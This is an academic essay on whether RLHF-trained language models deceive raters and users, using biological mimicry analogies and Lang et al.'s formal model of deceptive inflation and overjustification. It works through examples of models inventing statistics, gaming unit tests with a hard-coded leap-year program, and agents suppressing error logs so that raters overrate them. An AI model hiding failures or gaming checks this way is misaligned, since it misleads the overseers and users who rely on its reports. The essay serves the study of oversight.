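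But the stage differs from the encounter with the bear, because the audience knows that it is watching a play and the actor does not need anyone to believe in his death. Releasing a model does not put its users in that audience's position. They ask the same sort of question that was asked before release, and many of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers. They want to know whether the scheme paid for itself, and the invented figure still works only if they take it for a real one. A user who asks the model to make up a statistic for a character in a novel is more like the theater audience. A general warning that the model can make mistakes lies somewhere in between, but it doesn't tell the reader that this particular number is invented.

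Rating and later use could count as separate contexts if the model distinguished them. Suppose it invented statistics only for prompts that look like rating tasks and answered all other prompts honestly. Misleading would then be its function in rating tasks but not elsewhere. But users would then rarely see an invented statistic. If the model gives them one because it treats their questions like the raters' questions, that is some reason to count the two situations as the same context.

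Context also helps identify which type of output has the function of misleading. Krstić describes Kitui, a vervet monkey who gives leopard alarms when a strange male tries to join his group. The same call informs listeners when there is a leopard and misleads them when there isn't. Similarly, precise answers inform readers when the report contains the figure, but can have the function of misleading them when it doesn't. The late filer asked her question after the law had changed. That situation never came up in training, so the old deadline could not have been selected for misleading people in it.

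A critic of this reply will ask why, if contexts can be as narrow as "the report contains no such figure", they can't also be as narrow as "a rater is reading". The best answer is that the figure's absence changes how the output affects a reader's beliefs, while the reader's job does not. The critic is right about cases where the job does change this, as with the cut-off screens.

### Victims who did none of the selecting

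The user's false belief doesn't explain why the output exists. By itself, this is a weak reason to deny that the output deceives the user, because the same is true of most victims of deception. When a bird mistakes a stick insect for a twig, its mistake doesn't explain the insect's shape, which evolved because earlier birds made the same mistake.

Still, the bird belongs to a population that continues to select. If birds of its kind began to recognize the disguise, they would eat more stick insects, and the shape would become rarer. Users of a frozen model cannot influence it in this way. One could argue that the function lapses once selection stops. The reliance on recent history gives this some support, since a trait that nothing has selected for in a long time may well lose its function.

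But a trait loses its function over generations of a lineage. A single stick insect's shape still has the function of hiding it from birds after the last bird on the island dies. A frozen model is more like the single insect. No new variants compete with it, and all its outputs come from weights fixed in training, so the most recent selection is still the selection by raters. It is therefore hard to see how the passage of time alone could make its outputs mistaken rather than deceptive.

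Mimics that live away from their originals are a closer comparison. Some harmless snakes have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes, and the rings keep predators away. Artiga and Paternotte note that a mimic can persist where its original does not live because of gene flow from elsewhere, shrinking or expanding ranges, or other forms of selection. Suppose harmless ringed snakes keep arriving in a valley without coral snakes, and the valley's birds have no effect on how many arrive. One of these birds has inherited a fear of rings and leaves a snake alone. The rings exist because they fooled birds somewhere else, and it seems natural to say that they have deceived this bird too.

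Users likewise receive released outputs from a process in which they had no part. The comparison isn't exact, since real birds would presumably eat some of the snakes and so contribute a little to the selection. It also relies on a judgment about the valley that a defender of the benefit condition may not share. But that defender would have to say that the same rings deceive a bird on one side of the mountain and merely confuse a related bird on the other.

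### What the developers intended

If designers' intentions give artefacts their functions, a model's outputs may have the function of informing users, because that is what the developers intend. An invented statistic would then be a malfunction, like a thermometer reading that is two degrees off, and malfunctions can mislead people without deceiving them.

Krstić gives an example in which something has the function of misleading people, though nobody intends it to. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils because it made them look more attractive. According to research he cites, wide pupils are attractive because they suggest sexual interest. The women could not have known this and intended only to look beautiful. But if the research is right, the extract worked by giving people a false impression, and Krstić concludes that the women deceived others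 without intending to. Developers who want answers that raters approve of could be in a similar position, since they intend to get approval but may not know what produces it.

The women did not intend to *inform* anyone, so the example doesn't fully answer the objection. A made-up case comes closer. A farmer weeds her rice field by eye, pulling up every weed she recognises. The weeds that look like rice survive and set seed, and after many years most of the weeds look like rice. She wanted a field without weeds and never wanted to be fooled, but her mistakes gave the weeds' appearance the function of misleading. A visitor who takes the weeds for rice is misled by the same appearance.

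Unlike the farmer, who didn't design the weeds, the developers designed the model, so there is a stronger case that their intention determines what its outputs are for. But Artiga and Paternotte accept both intention and selection as sources of functions, and their definition doesn't make one cancel the other. The statistic can therefore be both a malfunction, because it fails to do what the developers wanted, and a deception, because it does what training selected it for.

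The objection succeeds only if artefacts get their functions solely from people's intentions. In that case, the argument's second premise fails, and the invented statistic deceives neither raters nor users unless somebody wanted it to mislead. I find no support for such a strict rule in these definitions, but someone who thinks of training as ordinary engineering has a reason to accept it.

### Whether users share the raters' habits

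Birch looks at the victim's history as well as the sender's. On his definition, a signal sent in a situation X is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The signal elicits some behaviour in the receiver.
2. The receiver behaves this way because the behaviour is beneficial in another situation, X′, and the signal raises the probability of X′ from the receiver's standpoint.
3. The sender sends the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that it can pass on.
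4. Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's behaviour in X.

The payoffs can go to anyone, including the receiver. In the babbler example, X is the presence of a predator and X′ is the presence of food. The fledglings approach because approaching has brought them food before, and the adults exploit this.

In the dock-workers case, X is that the report contains no such figure, X′ is that it does, and the behaviour is to accept the answer. Accepting precise figures usually serves people well. Raters learned this from textbooks, newspapers and colleagues before they were hired, as did the hurried reader, so she has the same disposition that the answer exploited in raters. The late filer also meets the first two conditions, since she trusted a date that would have been right under the old law. But raters approved that date when it was correct,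 so the output was not maintained by any benefit from people trusting it under the new law, and the fourth condition excludes her.

Raters also pick up habits from the job, such as the taste for hedging that InstructGPT's raters may have got from their instructions. An answer that exploits this habit in raters can't exploit it in a user who never received the instructions and finds hedging tiresome. Likewise, rings can exploit a bird in the valley that has inherited a fear of coral snakes, but not one whose ancestors never met any.

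Users can also lose the habit. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reports contain a rate of return, and the model quotes it correctly for 540 of them. For the other 400, it sometimes invents one. The probability that a quoted figure is real then depends on how often it does so:

| Share of the 400 reports for which the model invents a figure | Invented figures | Real figures | Probability that a quoted figure is real |
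|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 40 | 540 | 93% |
| 25% | 100 | 540 | 84% |
| 50% | 200 | 540 | 73% |
| 90% | 360 | 540 | 60% |

Before reading any answer, a user who knows these numbers assigns a 60 percent probability to the report containing a figure. In the first three rows, a quoted figure raises that probability, so an invented one can still exploit her. In the last row, a quoted figure leaves it at 60 percent, so the second condition fails. A user who doesn't know the model's record and reads its answers as she would a newspaper is still as easy to exploit as the raters were.

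It is harder to decide how to describe the behaviour, because Birch ties deception to what the receiver does, and raters and users do different things. A rater marks one answer as better than another, while the hurried reader might put the 23 percent in a memo. If the relevant behaviour is accepting the figure as genuine, both of them do it, and such answers became common because raters did it, so the answer deceives the user. If the behaviour is marking an answer as better, the reader never does it, and no payoff from writing memos has kept such answers common. The fourth condition then fails for the reader, and the answer can deceive only raters.

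The broader description explains more. Raters marked the answer as better because they accepted the figure, and accepting it also leads the reader to write her memo. But this description relies more on belief and less on observable behaviour. Birch wanted to avoid requiring belief so that his definition would also cover animals with very simple minds.

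## Whether a reward model can be misled, or only its raters

Raters never see most of the outputs that RLHF makes more common. They judge earlier outputs, and the reward model then scores new ones on its own.

Suppose that in March raters approve several hundred answers with made-up figures about ferry subsidies, school meals and flood defences. In May the model in training produces the dock-workers answer, the reward model gives it a high score, and similar answers become more likely. The hurried reader asks her question in September. Nobody has a false belief about the dock workers in May, and by then the raters have probably forgotten the answers they approved in March. It is therefore unclear whether training selected the dock-workers answer for causing a false belief and, if so, whose.

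The answer's function could be to raise a score, mislead the reward model, or mislead raters. If its function is only to raise a score, functional definitions of deception imply that the answer deceives nobody, including the hurried reader.

### The nearest effect

Krstić takes his account of functions from the philosopher Justin Garson. For Garson, an effect can become a trait's function by helping the trait persist within a population, not only by helping it multiply. Connections between brain cells can therefore acquire functions through learning even though they don't reproduce. Garson's account suits language models because their tendencies don't reproduce either. Garson also requires members of the population to affect one another's chances of survival. A model's possible answers to a prompt arguably meet this requirement, because their probabilities add up to one, so training can make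 one answer more likely only by making others less likely.

Often a chain of effects helps a trait persist, and Garson then takes the most immediate effect as the trait's function. On this view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of blood is a beneficial result of the beating.

In May, the reward model gives the dock-workers answer a high score, and the training algorithm makes such answers more likely. The high score seems to be the most immediate effect that helps the answer spread. No step in this sequence involves a false belief, so the answer would not have the function of misleading anyone.

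But the rule is harder to apply than the heart example suggests. When a snake plays dead, it first changes the light that reaches the predator's eyes. Krstić still holds that playing dead has the function of misleading, and he treats the predator's departure as the result. So "nearest" presumably means the nearest effect that explains the result, since otherwise no animal's display would have the function of misleading. A high score may be more like the predator's departure than like its mistaking the snake for dead. If so, we have to ask what produced the score.

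The best explanation is that the reward model gives invented figures high scores because raters believed such figures and approved them. If the raters had known the figures were invented, they would have chosen the honest answers, the developers would have fitted the reward model to those choices, and the dock-workers answer, which scored high in May, would have scored poorly.

The May answer can have the function of misleading raters even though it never misled one, because functions belong to types, and this type of answer spread because earlier examples misled raters. The reward model passes that success on to later answers, roughly as a firefly's genes pass her success on to daughters that have not yet met a male.

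### Mistakes that only the reward model makes

This defence fails when the reward model has a quirk that no rater shares. Suppose that answers ending with "I hope this clarifies the matter" won most of their comparisons in March because the better of two early models happened to write that sentence. The raters ignored it, but the reward model scores answers higher for including it, and by summer the model being trained ends every answer this way. The sentence spread because it raised scores, not because it misled anyone. It misleads a user who takes it as a sign of care, but the raters' beliefs give us no reason to say that it deceives her.

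Confident wording is a harder case, because a reward model can learn to favour confident errors from raters who never made a mistake. Suppose raters with plenty of time compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one confident answer and one hedged answer. The confident answer is the correct one in 800 pairs and the hedged answer in the other 200, and the raters choose correctly every time. If the reward model has only the wording to go on, the best fit puts the confident answer's score higher by

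$$\ln\frac{800}{200} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Suppose the confident answer to a new prompt is wrong, and the starting model gives it 20 percent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. With β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies those odds by 4², or 16, so the model then gives the wrong answer 80 percent of the time.

A user who trusts confident wording will believe this answer for much the same reason that the hurried reader believes the 23 percent. But confident wrong answers never fooled a rater, so the defence based on mistaken approval doesn't apply to them. If the answer deceives the user, it must do so because it has the function of misleading the reward model.

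It is hard to tell from how often a reward model agrees with raters whether it copied their mistakes or added many of its own. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with raters about as often as raters agreed with each other, but a reward model could do that while making either kind of error.

The three quantities that Wen and colleagues separate are more useful here. One could take a correct answer, make a second version with an invented figure or some other added feature, and ask which version a hurried person, an expert with unlimited time and the reward model each favour:

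| Hurried person | Expert with unlimited time | Reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added feature | Original | Added feature | The reward model learned a mistake that raters make |
| Original | Original | Added feature | The reward model has a quirk |
| Added feature | Added feature | Added feature | The feature improves the answer |
| Added feature | Original | Original | Raters make a mistake that the reward model did not learn |

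Even the pattern in the top row would not prove that raters' mistakes shaped the score. In the example, the reward model learned its preference for confident wrong answers from raters who were never wrong, and hurried people might well share that preference. To rule this out, one would have to check the original comparisons for cases where raters approved false answers with the feature.

### Whether a score can be false

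On a functional definition, an output can deceive a reward model only if the reward model can have a false representation. Artiga and Paternotte use "representation" broadly and don't require the receiver to have concepts. They leave open which theory of representation is right, but they describe a simple one in which a receiver can represent that C is the case if it has an internal mechanism whose function is to produce a certain state whenever C is the case.

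It seems that a reward model can be misled. Developers fit it to raters' choices, so a higher score for one output than another represents that raters would prefer the first. Only differences between scores matter, so a difference can be inaccurate even though a single score can't be true or false. For example, a difference that implies a 75 percent chance that a rater prefers the first output is badly wrong if raters would choose that output only 20 percent of the time.

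The dock-workers answer therefore does not mislead the reward model. Its high score is accurate because raters with three minutes would approve it. Those raters have the false beliefs, and the reward model correctly predicts what they will choose. The stock closing sentence, by contrast, makes the reward model's prediction inaccurate without fooling any rater. Likewise, the confident wrong answer gets a high score although raters with time to check would reject it.

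Developers may reply that they want the reward model to pick out good answers, not just ones raters like. If that intention determines its function, a high score represents that the answer is good, and the dock-workers answer misleads both the reward model and the raters. But during fitting, the reward model's loss goes up when it disagrees with the raters, even where they are wrong. So if its function comes from the fitting, the score represents what raters prefer. Artiga and Paternotte allow functions to come from either source, so their definition doesn't settle whether the reward model is misled.

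Suppose the confident wrong answer has the function of misleading the reward model. On Krstić's view, the user is then in the position of the deer that takes the snake for dead. The comparison is imperfect, because the deer and the predator make the same mistake, while the reward model misrepresents what raters prefer and the user has a false belief about the facts. But Artiga and Paternotte hold that a mimic works by causing the state that the original would have caused. Here the original is a confident correct answer, which would have received a high score from the reward model and convinced the user. The wrong answer does both because it resembles the correct one, which is some reason to say it deceives the user.

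This may be too permissive. If a designer's intention can supply the function, a thermometer represents the temperature, and holding a match under it misleads it. Artiga and Paternotte face a similar worry about bacteria, which can communicate but may not represent anything. They reply that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition, in which case they can be deceived. If they don't, some of their exchanges only look like deception because they share its usual features, such as benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. Someone who takes the second view of reward models will conclude that training exploits the models' weaknesses without deceiving them, and that the confident wrong answer misleads users but doesn't deceive them either.

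Definitions based on benefit avoid the problem of representation. Artiga and Paternotte point out that senders and receivers in game-theoretic models can be as simple as you like. Searcy and Nowicki's definition requires the receiver to register something and respond to it, which a reward model does when it gives confident wording a high score. But this doesn't support the claim that a frozen model deceives users, because their responses bring it no reward.

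**Repeated rounds of training should remove the reward model's quirks more easily than raters' mistakes.** On the simple theory, representations evolve first, and deception then evolves by making them false. RLHF has a similar order, since developers first fit the reward model and then optimise outputs against it. When developers collect new comparisons, raters see answers that exploit the reward model's quirks and can mark them down. But when new answers contain invented figures, raters believe the figures and approve the answers again. Over many rounds, the remaining errors should increasingly be ones that people also make. This strengthens the case that these errors deceive users, though the effect depends on how many of the new outputs raters read.

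Developers can also ask a language model, called an AI judge, whether an answer is correct. The content of its verdict is clearer than a score's because "correct" already has a meaning in English. If the judge accepts the 23 percent figure without having the report, its verdict is false, whatever one thinks of its internal states. It may even accept the figure for the same reason a rater would, having learned from human writing that precise figures usually have sources. Training against its verdicts could then select for false verdicts even if no rater made a mistake. Whether this counts as selection for misleading depends on whether the judge represents anything, which philosophers dispute for language models in general.

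### Tests that nobody has to believe

Automatic graders can select misleading outputs without making any error. A unit test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Developers can use such tests as a training signal. Wen and colleagues did this in a programming experiment, with two tests as the reward.

Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests cover only 2023 and 2024. One program checks whether the year is divisible by four, which gives the wrong result for 1900 and 2100. Another returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year. Both programs pass the tests and earn the same reward.

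The test results are accurate, because both programs gave the right result for 2023 and 2024. Training could therefore make the second kind of program very common without misleading anyone. A user who reads "all tests pass" may take it as evidence that the program works and be badly mistaken. But under functional definitions of deception, the program misleads her but does not deceive her, because false beliefs did not help make such programs common. The same is true of the program that divides by four, which looks like an ordinary mistake, so any difference between a bug and a trick would have to come from something other than the reward.

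Developers' beliefs could complicate this. Suppose they see the share of passed tests rise, conclude that the model is getting better at programming, and continue training for that reason. The outputs have then caused a false belief that helps programs of this kind spread. But the belief comes from the pass rate, which correct programs raise just as much, so it's a weak basis for saying that the leap-year program has the function of misleading.

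### Weeds selected by people and machines

The farmer whose weeding made weeds look like rice has real counterparts. When weeds evolve to resemble a crop under selection by farming, biologists call it Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. It involves a crop, a weed and an "operator" that tells them apart. McElroy writes in *Vavilovian Mimicry* that the operator may be a human, an animal or a machine.

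Barnyard grass is a weed that probably looks like rice in large part because of human weeding. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, the biologist Kenneth Olsen explains that Asian rice farmers traditionally weed by hand and easily spot any plant that sticks out. He and colleagues in China looked for traces of this selection in the genes of barnyard grass. One of the researchers writes in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* that in 2017 they grew over 800 samples from across China in an experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and repeated the experiment the next year with about 250 samples.

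Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) compared the genomes of 328 samples of the weed from the Yangtze basin. As seedlings, the rice-like plants hold their side shoots close to upright, as rice does. They descend from plants that did not look like rice, and the two groups separated about 1,000 years ago. The parts of the genome that show signs of selection contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, which controls the angle of the shoots. This is good evidence that selection acted on the plant's shape. The genetic evidence can't show who did the selecting, but hand weeding explains well why the weed resembles rice as a seedling.

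If weeders selected the grass, a visitor who mistakes it for rice is in the same position as the hurried reader. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* adds that a weeder may even pull up the crop instead of the mimic. Raters who compare answers can likewise accept the bad one and discard the good one, since preferring the invented figure means rejecting an honest answer.

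Rye also began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Because farmers removed the rye they recognised, it came to look like the other cereals. But it did better than wheat in cold places with poor soil, and people eventually grew it on purpose. Rye kept some of the features that had once helped it pass for wheat, but they don't deceive a baker who buys rye today. Precise figures in a model's answers could have a similar history. If developers gave raters the full reports and enough time to check them, such figures might remain common because they were true.

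False flax, a weed of flax fields, evolved under selection by winnowing machines, which blow seeds through the air so that different seeds land at different distances. False-flax seeds that travelled as far as flax seeds stayed with the crop, and farmers sowed them again. McElroy counts machines as operators and proposes counting herbicides too, so a weed could mimic a crop by surviving the same spray. Artiga and Paternotte define mimicry more narrowly, as having the function of causing a representational state in a receiver, so a winnowing machine or a herbicide cannot be the receiver because it has no such states.

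Suppose a buyer opens a sack of flax and mistakes the false flax in it for real flax because the seeds are the same size. The seeds mislead the buyer without deceiving her, because their size was selected for how far they fly in a winnowing machine, not for how they look to anyone. One could object that the farmer sowed the seeds because she also believed they were flax. But if she trusts the machine and sows whatever it keeps, as the developers trust their unit tests, her belief doesn't depend on how the seeds look.

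It would be different if the farmer had set the fan by eye, adjusting it until the seeds she took for flax landed in the right bin. Her mistakes would then be built into the setting, and the machine would repeat them after she stopped looking. A reward model is more like this machine. If the resemblance that fooled the farmer also makes the buyer mistake a seed for flax, there is a good case that the seed deceives the buyer, even though a machine selected it and the farmer never saw it.

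Some farm machinery now finds weeds with cameras and trained image-recognition software, which resembles a reward model even more closely. GROW describes work by Guy Coleman, a researcher in Copenhagen, and his colleagues on whether such machines could select for weeds that look like crops. *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which two generations of selection for wheat-like ryegrass changed the plants' shape, with a heritability of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. So ryegrass can respond quickly to such selection, but the experiment does not show that cameras have already produced mimics in farmers' fields.

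If they do, some weeds will survive by growing upright like wheat, and these will probably fool the farmer too. Others might survive because of a pale speck on the leaf that happened to appear only on wheat in the training photographs. The farmer will recognise those as weeds and pull them up.

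## A mathematical model of raters and users who see different things

Raters and users can see different parts of what a language model did. This happens often when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands and programs. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to look something up online doesn't see the pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what RLHF favours when a rater sees only part of what happened and rewards what she believes happened.

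### States, observations and estimates

In the model, a state is everything relevant about the agent's surroundings at one moment, and each run of the agent produces a sequence of states, s. The rater sees only a sequence of observations, O(s), and different sequences of states can look the same to her. The true value of a run, G(s), is how good she would think it was if she knew everything about it.

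Her belief, B(s′|o), is the probability she gives to s′ having happened after she observes o. It doesn't have to come from good reasoning, since the model allows any probabilities that add up to one. Her estimate of a run is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by her belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The rater chooses between two runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with her estimates as the scores. The developers' algorithm treats her as if she had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it learns her estimates and uses them as the true values.

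A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the average true value of the runs it produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of the rater's estimates of that value. The developers want a high J, but training raises J_obs.

### An installation that fails half the time

Suppose an agent tries to install software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 and failure 0. The agent can leave error messages in the log or suppress them, which doesn't affect whether the software works. The rater sees only the log. If it contains an error message, she knows the installation failed. If it doesn't, she gives success a probability of 0.9, so she estimates the outcome's value at 9.

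| Policy | Her estimate after a success | Her estimate after a failure | Her average estimate | True average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors visible | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Errors hidden | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though hiding them doesn't make any installation work. If the reward equals her estimates and β = 1, the gap of 4.5 multiplies the odds of hiding by e^4.5, or about 90. An agent that hid errors 1 percent of the time before training would then hide them about 48 percent of the time.

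A rater can be misled without being gullible. Suppose that before training, agents hide one failure in nine. Out of 18 installations, nine succeed and leave clean logs, eight fail visibly, and one fails with a clean log. Nine of the ten clean logs come from successes, so a rater who gives an installation with a clean log a 0.9 probability of success is exactly right. That estimate becomes wrong because training makes hiding more common.

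Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy precisely and reasons perfectly about it. She would assign success a probability of 0.5 after a clean log from an agent that always hides errors, and 1 after a clean log from an agent that never does. Her average estimate is 5 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by hiding errors. They call this case unrealistic because raters seldom know so much about the model they are judging.

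### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The definitions rely on two kinds of error. On each run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over the runs a policy produces. Lang and colleagues compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref, which in their main result is the truly best policy.

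- π shows **deceptive inflation** if $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The rater overestimates it by more, and it looks better to her.
- π shows **overjustification** if $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The rater underestimates it by less, but it is truly worse.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation relative to showing them. When errors are hidden, she overestimates half of the runs by 9, so her average overestimation error rises from 0 to 4.5. Her average estimate rises from 4.5 to 9. The underestimation error is 0.5 under both policies, because she always has some doubt when she sees a clean log after a real success.

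Both definitions compare the rater's beliefs with the truth, and neither includes the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions. Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on Park and colleagues' definition. The rise in overestimation represents the systematic false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent can therefore meet the definition of deceptive inflation even if suppressing errors is just a habit that training strengthened.

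The overestimation error is closely related to the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be correct. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the rater is always certain. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong and she accepts 20 of those, the average overestimation error is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 40 percent. If 75 are wrong and she accepts 30 of those, the overestimation error rises to 0.3 but the false positive rate is still 40 percent. Overestimation can therefore rise because the model makes more mistakes, even if those mistakes are no more convincing.

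Overjustification happens when an agent wastes effort proving that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare such an agent to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

It can also result from a rater's suspicion. In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 in the version used here. If CUDA installs only 10 percent of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But if the rater is 90 percent sure that the agent tried, failed and hid the error whenever CUDA doesn't appear in the log, she values stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. Trying with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and she estimates this correctly because she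 sees everything. Training therefore favours trying, even though the attempt will probably fail, because −2.5 is higher than her estimate for stopping. Telling raters to be more suspicious can thus replace deceptive inflation with a different problem.

### What the theorem needs

Suppose the policy π* has the highest true average and the policy π*_obs has the highest average estimate, but neither policy has both. According to the theorem, π*_obs must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

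Applying this to training requires several assumptions. The same states must always produce the same observations, and a single rater with fixed values must choose according to the formula. Developers must also have enough comparisons to learn her estimates exactly, and training must find the policy that maximises them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose this way, but consider the assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

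The installation example fits the definition of deceptive inflation but not the theorem, because both policies are truly worth 5. The theorem applies once hiding failures lowers a policy's true value. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −1 instead of 0, because somebody has to spend time finding out what went wrong. The rater's estimate after a clean log is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9.

| Policy | True average | Her average estimate | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
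|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors visible | 5 | 4.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Errors hidden | 4.5 | 8.9 | 4.95 | 0.55 |

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the average estimate minus the true average. Hiding lowers the true average and raises the average estimate, so the difference must grow, here from −0.55 to 4.4. It can grow only if the rater overestimates more or underestimates less. Here, all of the growth comes from overestimation.

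This step doesn't require either policy to be optimal, so it covers any policy that is worse than another but looks better. That is useful because developers penalise drift from the starting model, so real training stops short of the optimum. The step also doesn't depend on how the rater makes her choices. The demanding assumptions are needed only to show that training optimises for her estimates.

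By the same reasoning, a truly worse policy can be rated best only if the rater's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this bound explicitly in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. Here, the errors favour hiding by 4.95, and hiding loses only 0.5 in true value.

The appendix to Lang and colleagues' paper restates the theorem without requiring that π* fall short of the highest estimate, but the result can fail without this requirement. For example, suppose a rater is certain that every clean log means success. One agent installs the software, another does nothing, and both leave the same clean log, so she gives both an estimate of 10. The idle agent's overestimation error is higher, but it doesn't look better than the other agent, so this isn't deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification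 either, because she underestimates neither agent. The theorem in the main text excludes this tie.

Lang and colleagues also trained small agents on the choices of a simulated rater. With a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the theory predicted that training in the CUDA example would stop favouring hiding once the rater's suspicion passed 5/6, provided the installation had a good enough chance of success to be worth trying. In the experiments, the switch came exactly where predicted for various penalties and levels of suspicion. This confirms the calculations, but a simulated rater can't show how real people read logs.

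### Raters who see everything and still get it wrong

The original model attributes the rater's mistakes to missing observations. This explanation fits the installation log better than the dock-workers answer, whose raters could have opened the report but didn't have time to read it. The model also assumes that a person assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states, which Lang and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

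A later extension, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), deals with both problems by replacing beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. The true value of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. Her estimate applies the same weights to the features she believes are present, so she can be wrong about a proof even when she can see every line of it.

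In the dock-workers case, the feature might be that the report supports the answer. Suppose this feature is worth 10 and a hurried rater assigns probability 0.9 to its being present. Her estimate is then 9, but the feature is absent, so the true value is 0. The numbers are the same as for a failed installation with a clean log, but here the rater had access to the report and lacked the time to check it.

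Developers who knew what raters believed could in principle correct for it. If they knew that a rater thought a clean log meant success, they could infer that she was approving of success, not of the clean log itself. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and it produced the truly best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the rater's choices didn't reveal how much she minded it. The method also requires someone to write down what raters believe, which Li and colleagues consider impractical for open-ended tasks.

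Another approach is to let the rater find out what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish the value a person expects at the end of a conversation from the value she gets after acting on the advice. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from customers played by a language model. When the customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the benefit from their purchases fell. Showing them a simulated outcome before they rated the assistant greatly reduced the gap. In the installation example, this is like the rater running the software before she judges the agent. She would then estimate the value at 10 after a success and 0 after a failure, so hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's rating.

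### Three users

The rater is the only human in Lang and colleagues' model, so it doesn't cover a user who arrives after training and sees something different. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models a human and an AI assistant with separate observations, but it also includes only one human. The extension to three users below uses Lang and colleagues' measures but is not in their paper. It returns to the version of the example in which hiding carries no penalty.

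The developers freeze the weights of an agent that hides errors, and release it. The first user reads the same log as the rater and, when it is clean, also assigns a probability of 0.9 to success. The second ignores the log and runs the software, so she finds out immediately whether it works. The third never sees a log but has heard that the agent is reliable, so he assigns a probability of 0.9 to the success of every installation.

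| Person | Average estimate, errors visible | Average estimate, errors hidden | Overestimation error, errors visible | Overestimation error, errors hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rater | 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| User who reads the log | 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| User who runs the software | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| User who never sees a log | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first user's numbers are identical to the rater's, although her judgments didn't shape the agent. Hiding errors therefore misleads her in the same way and to the same extent as the rater, but doesn't mislead the second user at all.

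When errors are hidden, the third user is just as wrong as the first, but his mistake comes from what he heard about the agent. Hiding the errors did not mislead him, because he would have believed the same thing if the log had been full of error messages. Surveying users about whether their installations had worked would not distinguish him from the first user. One would have to compare their beliefs under both policies.

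A user can read the same log as the rater without being misled. A system administrator who knows that this agent always hides errors learns nothing from a clean log and gives success a probability of 0.5. He is still worse off than if the agent left errors visible, because he could then see when it had failed, but his average estimate stays at 5, so he doesn't overrate the agent.

Whether a user is misled like a rater therefore depends on what she sees and assumes, not on whether she took part in training. If the rater herself later uses the agent and runs the software, she discovers the failure as easily as the second user does. How many real users resemble the first one is an empirical question. Wen and colleagues recruited participants with relevant experience and did not examine how the results would change with more or less capable people.

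### Equal errors with different histories

The first user's numbers meet the definition of deceptive inflation if we put her estimates in place of the rater's. But the rater's higher estimate also explains why training favoured hiding, whereas the user's has no effect on the agent. The definition doesn't capture this difference because it requires only that the estimate be higher. People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether the agent deceives the user. Those who require the sender to gain from the receiver's response can say that it deceives only the rater, while those who define deception by function can say that it deceives both, unless the function is limited to raters' circumstances.

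The same error can arise even when training doesn't select for misleading raters. Suppose raters run the software before judging it, so training favours neither policy, but the agent uses an installation program that suppresses error messages by default. After a failure, the first user again reads a clean log and overestimates the result by 9. Under a functional definition of deception, the hidden error doesn't deceive her, because hiding errors didn't become common by causing false beliefs.

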